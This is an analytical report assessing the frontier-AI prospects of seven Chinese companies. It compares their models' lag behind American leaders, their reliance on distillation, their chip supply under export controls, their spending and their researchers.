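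Beijing can also stop some people from leaving. InfoCom describes rules that let the government bar citizens from going abroad for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens China's industrial or technological security. These rules are narrower than a travel ban on AI researchers. Such limits may help a company keep a few researchers, but they also make it harder for its staff to exchange ideas at foreign conferences. A Chinese researcher in California might also hesitate to return if they weren't sure they could leave again.

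The most serious weakness is probably how few chips there are per researcher. China has about 1.2 times as many researchers as the United States in Carnegie's sample. If the United States has 16 times as much computing power, the average American researcher has about 19 times as much to use. The low and high estimates of the American lead, five times and 30 times, would make that six or 36 times. This is only a rough guide, because many of these researchers work at universities and companies use many of their chips to serve customers. For a single company, an assessor should divide the chips available for research by the number of research and engineering staff.

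Hiring can reduce the number of chips per researcher. In June, Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would leave each with half as many. New staff can still improve data and software, but they would have to wait longer for chips to test their ideas.

### If AI does more of the research

AI that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results would make a large staff less valuable. Copies of a model could do some of the work of people a company lacks, but the copies and their experiments need chips. This would favour companies that already have plenty of computing power, and those with the best models, including models that developers use internally before anyone else can. Chinese companies are behind in both computing power and model quality.

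Chinese companies may have two advantages. If people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, a small team with good judgement could get much more done. And Lambert suggests that if self-improvement relies on data from users, Chinese companies could benefit from releasing their models sooner.

There is little evidence from China. DeepSeek's V3.2 paper describes an automated process that produced more than 1,800 practice environments for post-training, so software already does some work that people would otherwise do. The evidence from 2026 is mostly statements by executives, such as Eddie Wu's claim about Alibaba's models, which he made without giving a measured result. Useful evidence would be the share of a company's experiments that its models designed and ran without help, and how often those experiments led to a change in the next model. DeepSeek's plan to double its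 staff suggests that its managers still expect to need people.

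## The assessment applied to Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi all had large businesses before they trained language models. The same five questions apply to each company: how far its best model trails the leading models, how much of that model's performance comes from the company's own work, which chips it can use, whether it can pay for more chips, and who does its research.

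The most widely quoted figures are for electricity, so they give a fair idea of which company has the most room for chips but a poor one of how many it has. SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 data centres in China and expects ByteDance to have 5.3 gigawatts of capacity there by the end of 2026, Alibaba 3.9 and Tencent 2.4, according to 聯合新聞網. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, those 11.6 gigawatts could power about 8.3 million H100s. But Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together had acquired only 2.6 million H100-equivalents by June. Most of the capacity must therefore be running ordinary servers or less efficient chips, or standing empty. Goldman Sachs found in July that customers were filling new Chinese data centres more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce.

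### Alibaba

Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, became generally available on 16 November after a five-day preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as July's Qwen3.8-Max, and its weights are closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba claims it beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

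No independent evaluator appears to have published a lag for either model. At the end of November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 points, so Qwen4-Max had either scored lower or not yet received a score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* adds that users seemed to like Qwen4-Max less. The latest measured lag for an Alibaba flagship is 5.3 months, for Qwen3-Max in September 2025, but that estimate is very uncertain, so Alibaba's current lag is best recorded as unknown.

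Alibaba's executives are more confident. In June, Chi Zhang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's finance-industry business, said China was only "100 days behind" the United States (Shen 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). That is about half the lag CAISI found for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out the same month.

Alibaba pretrains its own models, but it appears to depend heavily on other developers, since Anthropic attributes more exchanges with Claude to Alibaba than to any other company. The small model Qwen4-35B-A3B may be a fairer test of Alibaba's own research. Alibaba published the model's weights on 4 December, and the model uses the latest Qwen architecture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Competitors can now inspect that design and decide whether it is worth copying.

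Alibaba's access to chips is less secure than its size suggests. Paul Triolo says it relies heavily on overseas data centres, which the November rule restricts. If Qwen4-Max activates between 3% and 5.5% of its parameters, like Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took roughly 1.3 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finishing that in 100 days would take 3,800 to 7,000 H100s, five to nine times as many as a foreign data centre can supply without a licence. Unless its suppliers get licences, Alibaba will have to train its next flagship mostly in China.

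Alibaba has its own chip designer, T-Head. In August it introduced systems built on T-Head's M890 chip that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and it plans to release the faster V900 in early 2027, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training one, and no flagship model is publicly known to have been trained on either chip. T-Head also needs another company to manufacture its designs. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* reports that American rules are making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and Samsung, and that SMIC has struggled to expand.

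Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the September quarter, up 60% from a year earlier but down from 67.8 billion in the June quarter. Over the two quarters, it spent at nearly twice the rate of its original plan, which was 380 billion yuan over three years. The spending has exceeded its cash flow, with an outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, and in August it launched a $10 billion sale of new shares, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

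In September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. On 19 November he said that changes in countries' rules on computing power might lead the company to lower its long-term target and its overall investment. He still expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so any cut would probably affect later years most. His comment is still notable because he talks more openly about superintelligence than any other Chinese executive.

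In January this year, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He stepped down in March. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, which suggests that the team doesn't depend on one person, although some of the work on those models may have started under him. Alibaba has also put its foundation-model laboratory in the same unit as the Qwen consumer app and its office software. That unit lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the September quarter, and Alibaba attributed the loss partly to the cost of running the app. Pressure to reduce that loss may make it harder for the unit's researchers to get chips for experiments with no commercial use.

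The best case for Alibaba as a contender is that it has a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, a chip designer, a cloud business and a chief executive who wants to train a model two to four times larger. The main reason for doubt is that it may depend on American companies for chips, which it rents abroad, and for answers from Claude. Both became harder to get this autumn.

### ByteDance

ByteDance's Seed team makes the models behind Doubao, its AI assistant. ByteDance's best language model has no independently measured lag comparable with CAISI's figures for DeepSeek and Z.ai.

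One reason is that its leading models are closed. Outsiders can't run a closed model on their own computers, so an evaluator who tested it on secret questions would have to send those questions to ByteDance's servers. Outsiders also can't see how many parameters a closed model has, so they can't use the usual formula to estimate its training compute.

The other reason is that ByteDance is private. Alibaba and Tencent have to tell shareholders each quarter what they spent, but figures for ByteDance come mostly from unnamed people. A little evidence comes from its suppliers. SemiAnalysis built its estimate by tracking more than 60 data-centre operators, some of which are listed and publish accounts. Tracking these operators can show how much space ByteDance rents, but not what it does there.

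Outsiders can see ByteDance's success in video, where its Seedance generator, now at version 2.5, has "pushed aside all rivals", according to the Los Angeles Times. A company can't make a leading video model without good researchers, a lot of data and a large cluster, so Seedance is evidence that the Seed team can manage a difficult training project. But the competition is weaker than in language models. OpenAI shelved its video tool, Sora, because it cost too much to run, and DeepSeek chose not to enter the field. ByteDance has also cut its prices to as much as 99% below the market rate, according to Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, so Seedance's popularity is partly a result of its price. Before calling a company's AI close to the frontier, an evaluator would also want to see it prove a theorem or finish a week-long programming project, which require different skills from making convincing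 video.

It is just as uncertain how much of ByteDance's language-model ability is its own. Anthropic didn't name ByteDance among the companies that distilled Claude, but that is only weak evidence that it developed this ability itself.

ByteDance has about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, more than any other company, and leases nearly all of it. Leasing a building in China is less risky than it sounds, because a company can install its own chips there. ByteDance's position abroad is weaker because it has had to rent the advanced chips as well. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* lists it as the main tenant of a site in Johor, Malaysia, with other capacity in Singapore, Norway, Finland and Texas. TikTok accounts for much of this overseas capacity. The November rule exempts recommendation systems like TikTok's, so ByteDance could keep many of these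 sites but still lose most of its ability to train models abroad.

ByteDance is also designing its own chips. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) describes a central processor developed with the American company Qualcomm. Central processors do little of the arithmetic in training, so the AI chips ByteDance is also developing matter more for this assessment. It plans to spend more on its own AI chips in 2027, while still buying from Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon.

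ByteDance's clearest strength is money. Its net profit fell by less than 10% to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue grew by around 30%, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In May it raised its capital spending plan for the year by at least 25% and gave Chinese chips a larger share, according to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. If the increase was from the $23 billion it was planning late last year, the new plan would be about $29 billion or more. Profits at the first-half rate would cover that, whereas Alibaba's cash flow does not cover its own capital spending.

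Little is public about the researchers. Wu Yonghui, who had spent many years at Google, took charge of Seed's basic research in early 2025, so the team has a leader who has worked at the scale of the best American developers. But an assessor can't see how many senior people stay or how many chips each can use.

ByteDance could be the strongest of the four. It has the most data-centre space and the most comfortable finances, and if its language models are close to Moonshot's, it is better placed than Moonshot to build the next ones. But no outside measurement places its language models near the frontier. This lack of information justifies a wider range of probabilities than for the other companies, but it isn't proof of weakness. An assessor should reassess ByteDance as soon as someone tests the models properly.

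### Tencent

Tencent calls its models Hunyuan, or Hy for short. It released Hy4 on 4 November (Tencent, 2026). The model has 770 billion parameters, up from 295 billion in Hy3, and Tencent says the preview version activated 49 billion of them for each token.

Public rankings of Hy4 differ. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that the preview came 23rd on a web-development leaderboard. DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026) reports that Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on another leaderboard, Agent Arena, at its full launch. Both results could be accurate, because the finished model is better than the preview and the two leaderboards cover different work. Neither ranking measures Hy4's lag in months.

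In Tencent's own tests, Hy4 beat GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on every task and had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent admitted that Hy4 trails the best closed models in research-level mathematics, long programming projects, advanced questions about images and improving AI models. Apart from the image questions, these are much closer to what superintelligence requires than the office tasks Tencent built Hy4 for.

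Anthropic didn't name Tencent either, so Tencent's dependence on distillation is unknown and may be low. A weak score on hacking tasks is a possible sign of distillation, but it would be poor evidence in Hy4's case because Tencent removed material on offensive hacking from the model's training.

Tencent owns and leases its Chinese data centres in roughly equal parts. Its largest Chinese chip supplier is Huawei, and Tencent has a stake in another, Enflame. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips cost two to four times as much for the same computing power. On that estimate, moving half the budget would leave Tencent with about 63% to 75% of the computing power it had planned to buy, if Chinese manufacturers could fill the order.

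Tencent has plenty of money. Its capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the September quarter, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. That is more than it spent in all of 2025. Tencent also reports cash payments for capital expenditure, which were 65.1 billion yuan, so figures in different articles often don't match. Free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Those payments were therefore about 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's net profit of 63.6 billion. Tencent's executives expect spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

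Lack of money can't explain why Tencent's models have trailed. If Tencent trained Hy4 on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a seventh of what GPT-5 took. About 2,600 H100s could do that in 100 days, and renting them would cost $12 million to $31 million. Even ten times that amount, to cover experiments and post-training, would be less than 3% of Tencent's capital expenditure for one quarter.

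A chip shortage partly explains Tencent's position, since the company couldn't get all the chips it wanted in 2025. But DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters in 2024 using far fewer resources, while Tencent's Hy3 had less than half as many parameters. Management is probably also a factor. Boursorama's *Tencent : croissance ralentie du chiffre d'affaires au 3T* (2026) reports that the founder, Pony Ma, compared the company's earlier AI work to a ship "full of leaks".

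Tencent responded by hiring Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. In January, when Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers below 20%, Yao said China could realistically catch up in three to five years. He named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. He and Lin may disagree less than it appears, because catching up is easier than overtaking. Tencent has changed direction since Yao arrived: Hy4 is more than twice the size of Hy3, and the company says Hy5 will be larger again. However, one release is not enough to show that Tencent will keep improving faster than its rivals.

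The argument for Tencent is that its models have been small by choice or through bad management, and it has enough cash to correct either. But it has had the cash for years and is still behind other Chinese companies that are themselves behind the Americans. By its own account, it is also weakest at the work that matters most here.

### Xiaomi

In September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *小米Q3财报出炉* (杨, 2026). The lead was narrow, at 46.3 to 45 for GLM-5.3 by Xiaomi's account, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had taken the top position by late November. The ranking places Xiaomi among the best Chinese developers, but nobody has converted it into a lag comparable with CAISI's figures.

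Xiaomi's count is the smallest of Anthropic's five counts of exchanges with Claude, but it covers only 20 days, so a rating of moderate dependence is reasonable. Almost nothing is public about Xiaomi's chips. The company isn't among the five in SemiAnalysis's list of data-centre capacity. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reported that Xiaomi's capital expenditure in the September quarter was only 3.6 billion yuan, which also has to cover car and phone production.

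Xiaomi plans to invest 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in AI in 2026, according to 东方财富网's *小米CFO林世伟：小米AI相关收入持续增加* (2026). At $2 to $5 an hour for each chip, this would pay for two to five 100-day runs on 100,000 H100s, if Xiaomi could get that many chips and spent the money on little else. But the total also covers AI for phones, cars and household devices, and the businesses that pay for it are earning less. City News Service's *Xiaomi Q3 Profit Drops on Slower Smartphone, Auto Sales* reports that net profit fell 68% to 3.9 billion yuan in the September quarter as sales of phones and cars declined. Planned AI spending for 2026 is about four times that quarter's profit.

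Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined Xiaomi's MiMo team in 2025. Her move is an example of how experience spreads between companies, and it helps explain why Xiaomi took less than two years to get from its first MiMo models to the top of the open-weight ranking.

Xiaomi's rapid improvement is the best reason to take it seriously, since a team that improves so fast may not have reached its limit. But it also makes a high open-weight ranking less impressive for any company. If a phone maker can reach the front of the group behind the leader in under two years, using published methods, experienced recruits and some help from other companies' models, then getting there is much easier than it used to be. None of those advantages would help Xiaomi pass the leader, and it has less money to spend on trying than Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent.

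### How a company's other businesses compete for its chips

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have more money and users than any Chinese start-up, yet start-ups have made the best Chinese models for most of the past two years. Having so many users may hold the large companies back more than slowness, the usual explanation, because every popular AI product needs chips that could otherwise go to research.

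Tencent has published enough to estimate how many chips it needs to run WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office tasks. More than 10 million people use WorkBuddy each day, and they use over 100 trillion tokens a day. If Hy4 processed all of those tokens from scratch, one day of WorkBuddy would take about 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the estimate for Hy4's entire pretraining. The true figure is much lower, because agents read the same text repeatedly and servers can reuse most of that work, and smaller models may handle some requests. But even if nine-tenths of the tokens required no computation, WorkBuddy would still need about 29,000 H100s, eleven times as many as the pretraining run needed.

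Outside customers also want the chips that these companies could use for research. In 2025 Tencent kept its scarce chips for itself and accepted slower growth in its cloud business. In the September quarter of 2026 it moved more of them to customers, and cloud revenue rose 35%. At Alibaba, cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64%. Shareholders can see that revenue in the next quarterly report, while a research experiment may take a year to produce anything, or may never do so.

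There are two good objections to this explanation. A company can serve users on chips that are poor for training, such as the H20, so a popular app takes less from research than one would expect from the totals. Google also serves an enormous number of users and remains among the leading developers. Other businesses therefore don't prevent a company from reaching the frontier, but they do more harm when chips are scarce, because the company then has to choose between its customers and its researchers. The November rule will make that choice harder for all four companies.

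The size of the companies' next models will show whether they are giving chips to their own laboratories or to cloud customers. Alibaba has promised models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and Tencent has promised a larger Hy5. If these models arrive in 2027 at the promised size, the laboratories are getting the chips they need. If the companies release cheaper versions of their current models while their cloud revenue keeps rising, the chips are probably going to customers.

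| | Alibaba | ByteDance | Tencent | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best general model | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Seed models behind Doubao | Hy4 (November 2026) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026) |
| Independently measured lag | Unknown now; 5.3 months in September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; briefly the top open-weight model |
| Dependence on others' models | High | Unknown | Unknown, possibly low | Moderate |
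| Chips | Own designs; heavy use of overseas data centres | Most data-centre space in China; own designs in development | Huawei and Enflame; $4.2 billion Nvidia plan for 2027 in doubt | Almost nothing public |
| Money | Capital expenditure of 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter; negative cash flow | $20 billion profit in the first half of 2026 | Capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the September quarter; large profits | 16 billion yuan for AI in 2026; falling profits |
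| People | Qwen's leader left in March | Research head came from Google | Chief AI scientist came from OpenAI | Recruited from DeepSeek |
| Most useful missing evidence | An independent test of Qwen4-Max | An independent test of any flagship language model | A measured lag for Hy4 on long tasks | The number of chips it can use for training |

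## The assessment applied to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai sell little besides AI models, so they don't have to share their chips with a shopping site or a phone business. One of the three has usually had the best-scoring Chinese model, but they depend on other companies for most of what they need to train their next models. The five questions about lag, own work, chips, money and people are easier to answer for these three than for the large companies, because independent evaluators have tested models from all three.

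### DeepSeek

DeepSeek made its name with V3, released on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released on 20 January 2025. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3, and the finished V4 Pro on 13 August (DeepSeek, 2026). CAISI estimated that the preview was about eight months behind the leading American models. Techzine judged V4 less competitive against its rivals than R1 had been against its own (*Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros*).

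V4 Pro was DeepSeek's flagship for only a month. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and four days later it began sending all V4 Pro requests to the new model, which it said was better, faster and cheaper. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and activates 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. V3 activates 37 billion for both, so V4.1 Flash needs about a fifth as much arithmetic as V3 to read a text. This greatly reduces the computation AI agents need, because they read far more than they write.

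DeepSeek's 17 October update scored 77 on DeepSWE, a software-development test, compared with 74 for Claude Opus 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Those are DeepSeek's own results. On the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index ten days later, a version of V4.1 Flash was far below the leader. No evaluator appears to have published how many months V4.1 Flash lags behind, so the best figure for DeepSeek is still the eight-month lag CAISI measured for V4 Pro.

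V4.1 Flash is also weak evidence of whether DeepSeek can manage a bigger training run. If DeepSeek pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens with 16 billion active parameters, the run took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3 took two years ago. A larger model with the same design would be better evidence. DeepSeek has said V4.1 Pro is coming, but it wasn't on the company's release list on 10 November.

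Of the three companies, DeepSeek has the best record of inventing methods that rivals adopt, but according to Anthropic's figures it is also one of the heaviest users of Claude. DeepSeek credits part of October's improvement to reinforcement learning in which the model gives feedback on its own work. If this method keeps working, DeepSeek will need fewer answers from other companies' models, though so far the only evidence for it is DeepSeek's own account.

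DeepSeek appears not to have enough chips to serve its users reliably. In mid-October its servers were unreachable for about five hours, which some experts blamed on a shortage of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Slowdowns had become more common as developers adopted its cheap models.

Huawei's chips now handle some of this load. On 1 December DeepSeek published results from serving V4.1 Flash to the public on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 205 on an unnamed competing chip. At the same prices, each Ascend brought in about 37% as much revenue per hour as the competitor. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* identifies the competitor as Nvidia's B200 and adds that the 950DT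 does slightly better than the H200 at serving users. This is a good result for a company that can't legally buy a B200, but serving users is easier than training a model.

V5 will be the harder test. Several people in the supply chain said in November that DeepSeek plans to pretrain it on Ascend chips, according to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 and a 2027 target. At its planned peak speed, a 950 would do about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100. A run as large as GPT-5's would take nearly 40,000 of them for 100 days, if they ran as efficiently as Nvidia's chips. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its older 910C chips this year, so it could probably supply 40,000 950s to a favoured customer. Keeping them working together for three months is likely to be harder.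 Huawei is still testing the large 950DT systems it designed for training, and expects to supply them in quantity around the end of the year.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the move to Huawei chips has delayed its models. The one known setback is an Ascend training run that DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete in 2025. DeepSeek took less than eight months to get from V2 to V3, and at that pace V4 would have arrived about eight months earlier than it did. The failed run probably explains only part of that gap, because V4 was a much larger project and DeepSeek also released V3.1 and V3.2 in the meantime. A second failure could cause a longer delay, because V5 is supposed to be the company's next generation and there may be no Nvidia cluster large enough to move the run to.

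Money is less of a problem for DeepSeek than it was. Liang Wenfeng used to fund the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. This year it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. About 20 billion yuan of that came from Liang. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. The exception is China's national AI investment fund, which invested directly and can vote. Reuters reported these terms but couldn't verify them, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

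If the terms are right, Liang can put research ahead of profit for years without shareholders forcing him to stop, although the state now has a vote. The amount would also pay for one to three frontier projects, each built around a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s and including experiments and post-training. DeepSeek has no legal way to get that many H100s, so chips are its main constraint for now.

The new money would also cover salaries for the doubling of staff that Semafor reported in June. But the extra researchers will need chips as well, and most of those would have to come from Huawei.

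DeepSeek's original research, patient owner and early work with Huawei make it the most likely of the three to keep going if American chips and model outputs become unavailable. The main reasons for doubt are that it has the longest independently measured lag of the three and that its next flagship depends on a kind of training run it reportedly failed to complete last time.

### Moonshot

Kimi K3 put Moonshot third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) had passed it, according to The Korea Times. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out, the shortest lag for any recent flagship from these three companies.

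Moonshot responded on 24 October by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model is a further-trained version of K3, and in Moonshot's own tests it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents work on a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. K3.1 Pro was behind both on a computer-aided design test. By late November, it had regained the lead for Moonshot among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, but it was still a long way behind the best American model.

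There is good evidence that Moonshot can do its own research. It developed MuonClip, a version of the Muon optimiser that regularly rescales parts of the attention mechanism to keep training stable, and used it to pretrain Kimi K2. Moonshot said the whole run went without incident, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Kimi K3 has also done the kind of work that AI companies do for themselves. It wrote a compiler for programs that run on graphics chips, and on some workloads the compiler matched or beat the standard tools. In a separate 48-hour run without human help, K3 designed a chip for a very small model.

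In *Import AI 465*, Clark points out that Moonshot didn't claim to have used any of this in training Kimi K3. He also finds the model somewhat brittle, and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is judging a competitor, but Moonshot itself admitted that users would find K3 clearly worse than the best American models, which supports his view.

K3.1 Pro will make it harder to find out how much Moonshot relies on distillation. Unusually weak hacking results can be a sign of distillation, but Moonshot says it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution. A low score on an outside test could now result from either distillation or the precaution.

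Chips are Moonshot's greatest weakness. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. According to The Business Times, The Information also reported in November that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

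At $2 to $5 an hour per H100, the $150 million in Moonshot's cancelled deal would rent the equivalent of 3,400 to 8,600 H100s for a year. That is four to 12 times what a foreign data centre can now supply to a Chinese company without a licence. Repeating K3's pretraining would take 4,400 to 8,100 H100s for 100 days, if K3 activates 3% to 5.5% of its 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because the length of the contract isn't known, but it suggests that the deal would have given Moonshot roughly enough chips to pretrain another model like K3.

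Moonshot has been much more successful at raising money. It closed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion, up from $31.5 billion in the summer, and hopes to raise up to $5 billion by listing in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, and people familiar with the company expect $2 billion by December. All of this comes from unnamed sources and could change. Chinese regulators have opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, and investors may pay less for a company that can't say when its next flagship will be ready.

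Less is public about Moonshot's researchers than about DeepSeek's. Yang Zhilin, the founder, taught at Tsinghua University and had worked at Google and Meta. The best evidence about the rest of the team is that it built K2, K2.5 and K3 within about a year and that competitors have adopted its work on Muon.

Moonshot would rank first among the three if judged only on its models. But it has the least secure access to the chips it needs to build another model, and the $5 billion it hopes to raise can't buy computing power that suppliers aren't licensed to sell.

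### Z.ai

Z.ai has released three main models since June. GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*). CAISI put its lag at six months. In August, GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 68 cents per task, compared with 84 cents for K3. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November. Z.ai claims that it matches much larger models, but no independent evaluator appears to have confirmed this.

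The day before GLM-5.4 launched, the Chinese technology site 快科技 predicted in *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) that the model would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and might not even beat Google's mid-range model.

All three models seem to share the same pretraining. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more post-training, and GLM-5.4 also builds on an existing model of about the same size. So the recent releases are good evidence of Z.ai's skill at post-training, but they don't show that it can complete a much larger pretraining run. GLM-5.3's results fit this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, but did less well on tests of general knowledge.

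Z.ai needed more practice environments for GLM-5.3 than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the correct solution, and used a grader only if it accepted a correct answer and rejected an unfinished one. The checks are careful, and building environments this way could reduce the company's need to buy them. Anthropic says Z.ai had Claude write and solve training tasks, so whether the method makes Z.ai more independent depends on which model the agents ran on.

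Z.ai's access to chips is probably more secure than Moonshot's, but the evidence is limited. VOA reports that Z.ai has been working with Huawei on systems that use Ascend chips, and Paul Triolo doesn't name Z.ai among the developers that rely most on overseas data centres. But a source told Reuters that the new American rule on overseas data centres could delay GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.ai was counting on some rented chips for its largest run.

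Z.ai (Zhipu) is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology. This makes little difference for advanced chips, because any Chinese company needs a licence for those. It matters more for other equipment and software, and it may make foreign suppliers and investors more cautious. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China mentions the listing and has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, so pressure for further restrictions is likely.

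Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, so unlike the other two it has to publish accounts. In 2025 it had revenue of 724 million yuan ($105 million), up 132%, and lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million), according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). Its spending on research and development rose 45%. Some of the loss may reflect the accounting treatment of early investors' rights, so the company probably used less than 4.7 billion yuan in cash. Revenue has grown very quickly since 2025.

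Z.ai can afford GLM-5.5 if it can get the chips. Renting 5,000 to 9,000 H100s for 100 days would cost between $24 million and $108 million, and perhaps five times as much with experiments and post-training. The company's planned share listing in mainland China would pay for larger runs later. But Chinese technology shares have fallen sharply since July, so the listing may raise less than the company hoped in June.

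In August Z.ai's researchers matched a model more than three times the size of their own, which is the best reason to expect more from the company. But caution is warranted because it has been improving the same pretrained model for at least five months and is late with the next one.

### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Reuters reported both delays on 26 November, citing only unnamed sources. Two of them said that Z.ai had missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5. One of the two said that better defences against distillation had already held up the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. The same source said that Z.ai hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but that the American rule on overseas computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

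The defences are supposed to explain why Z.ai missed November, and the chip rule why it might miss December. 快科技, writing four days before Reuters, also expected GLM-5.5 in December, so Reuters isn't the only source for the missed November date. But the site attributed the pressure on Chinese developers to a shortage of computing power and worse funding conditions, and didn't mention distillation.

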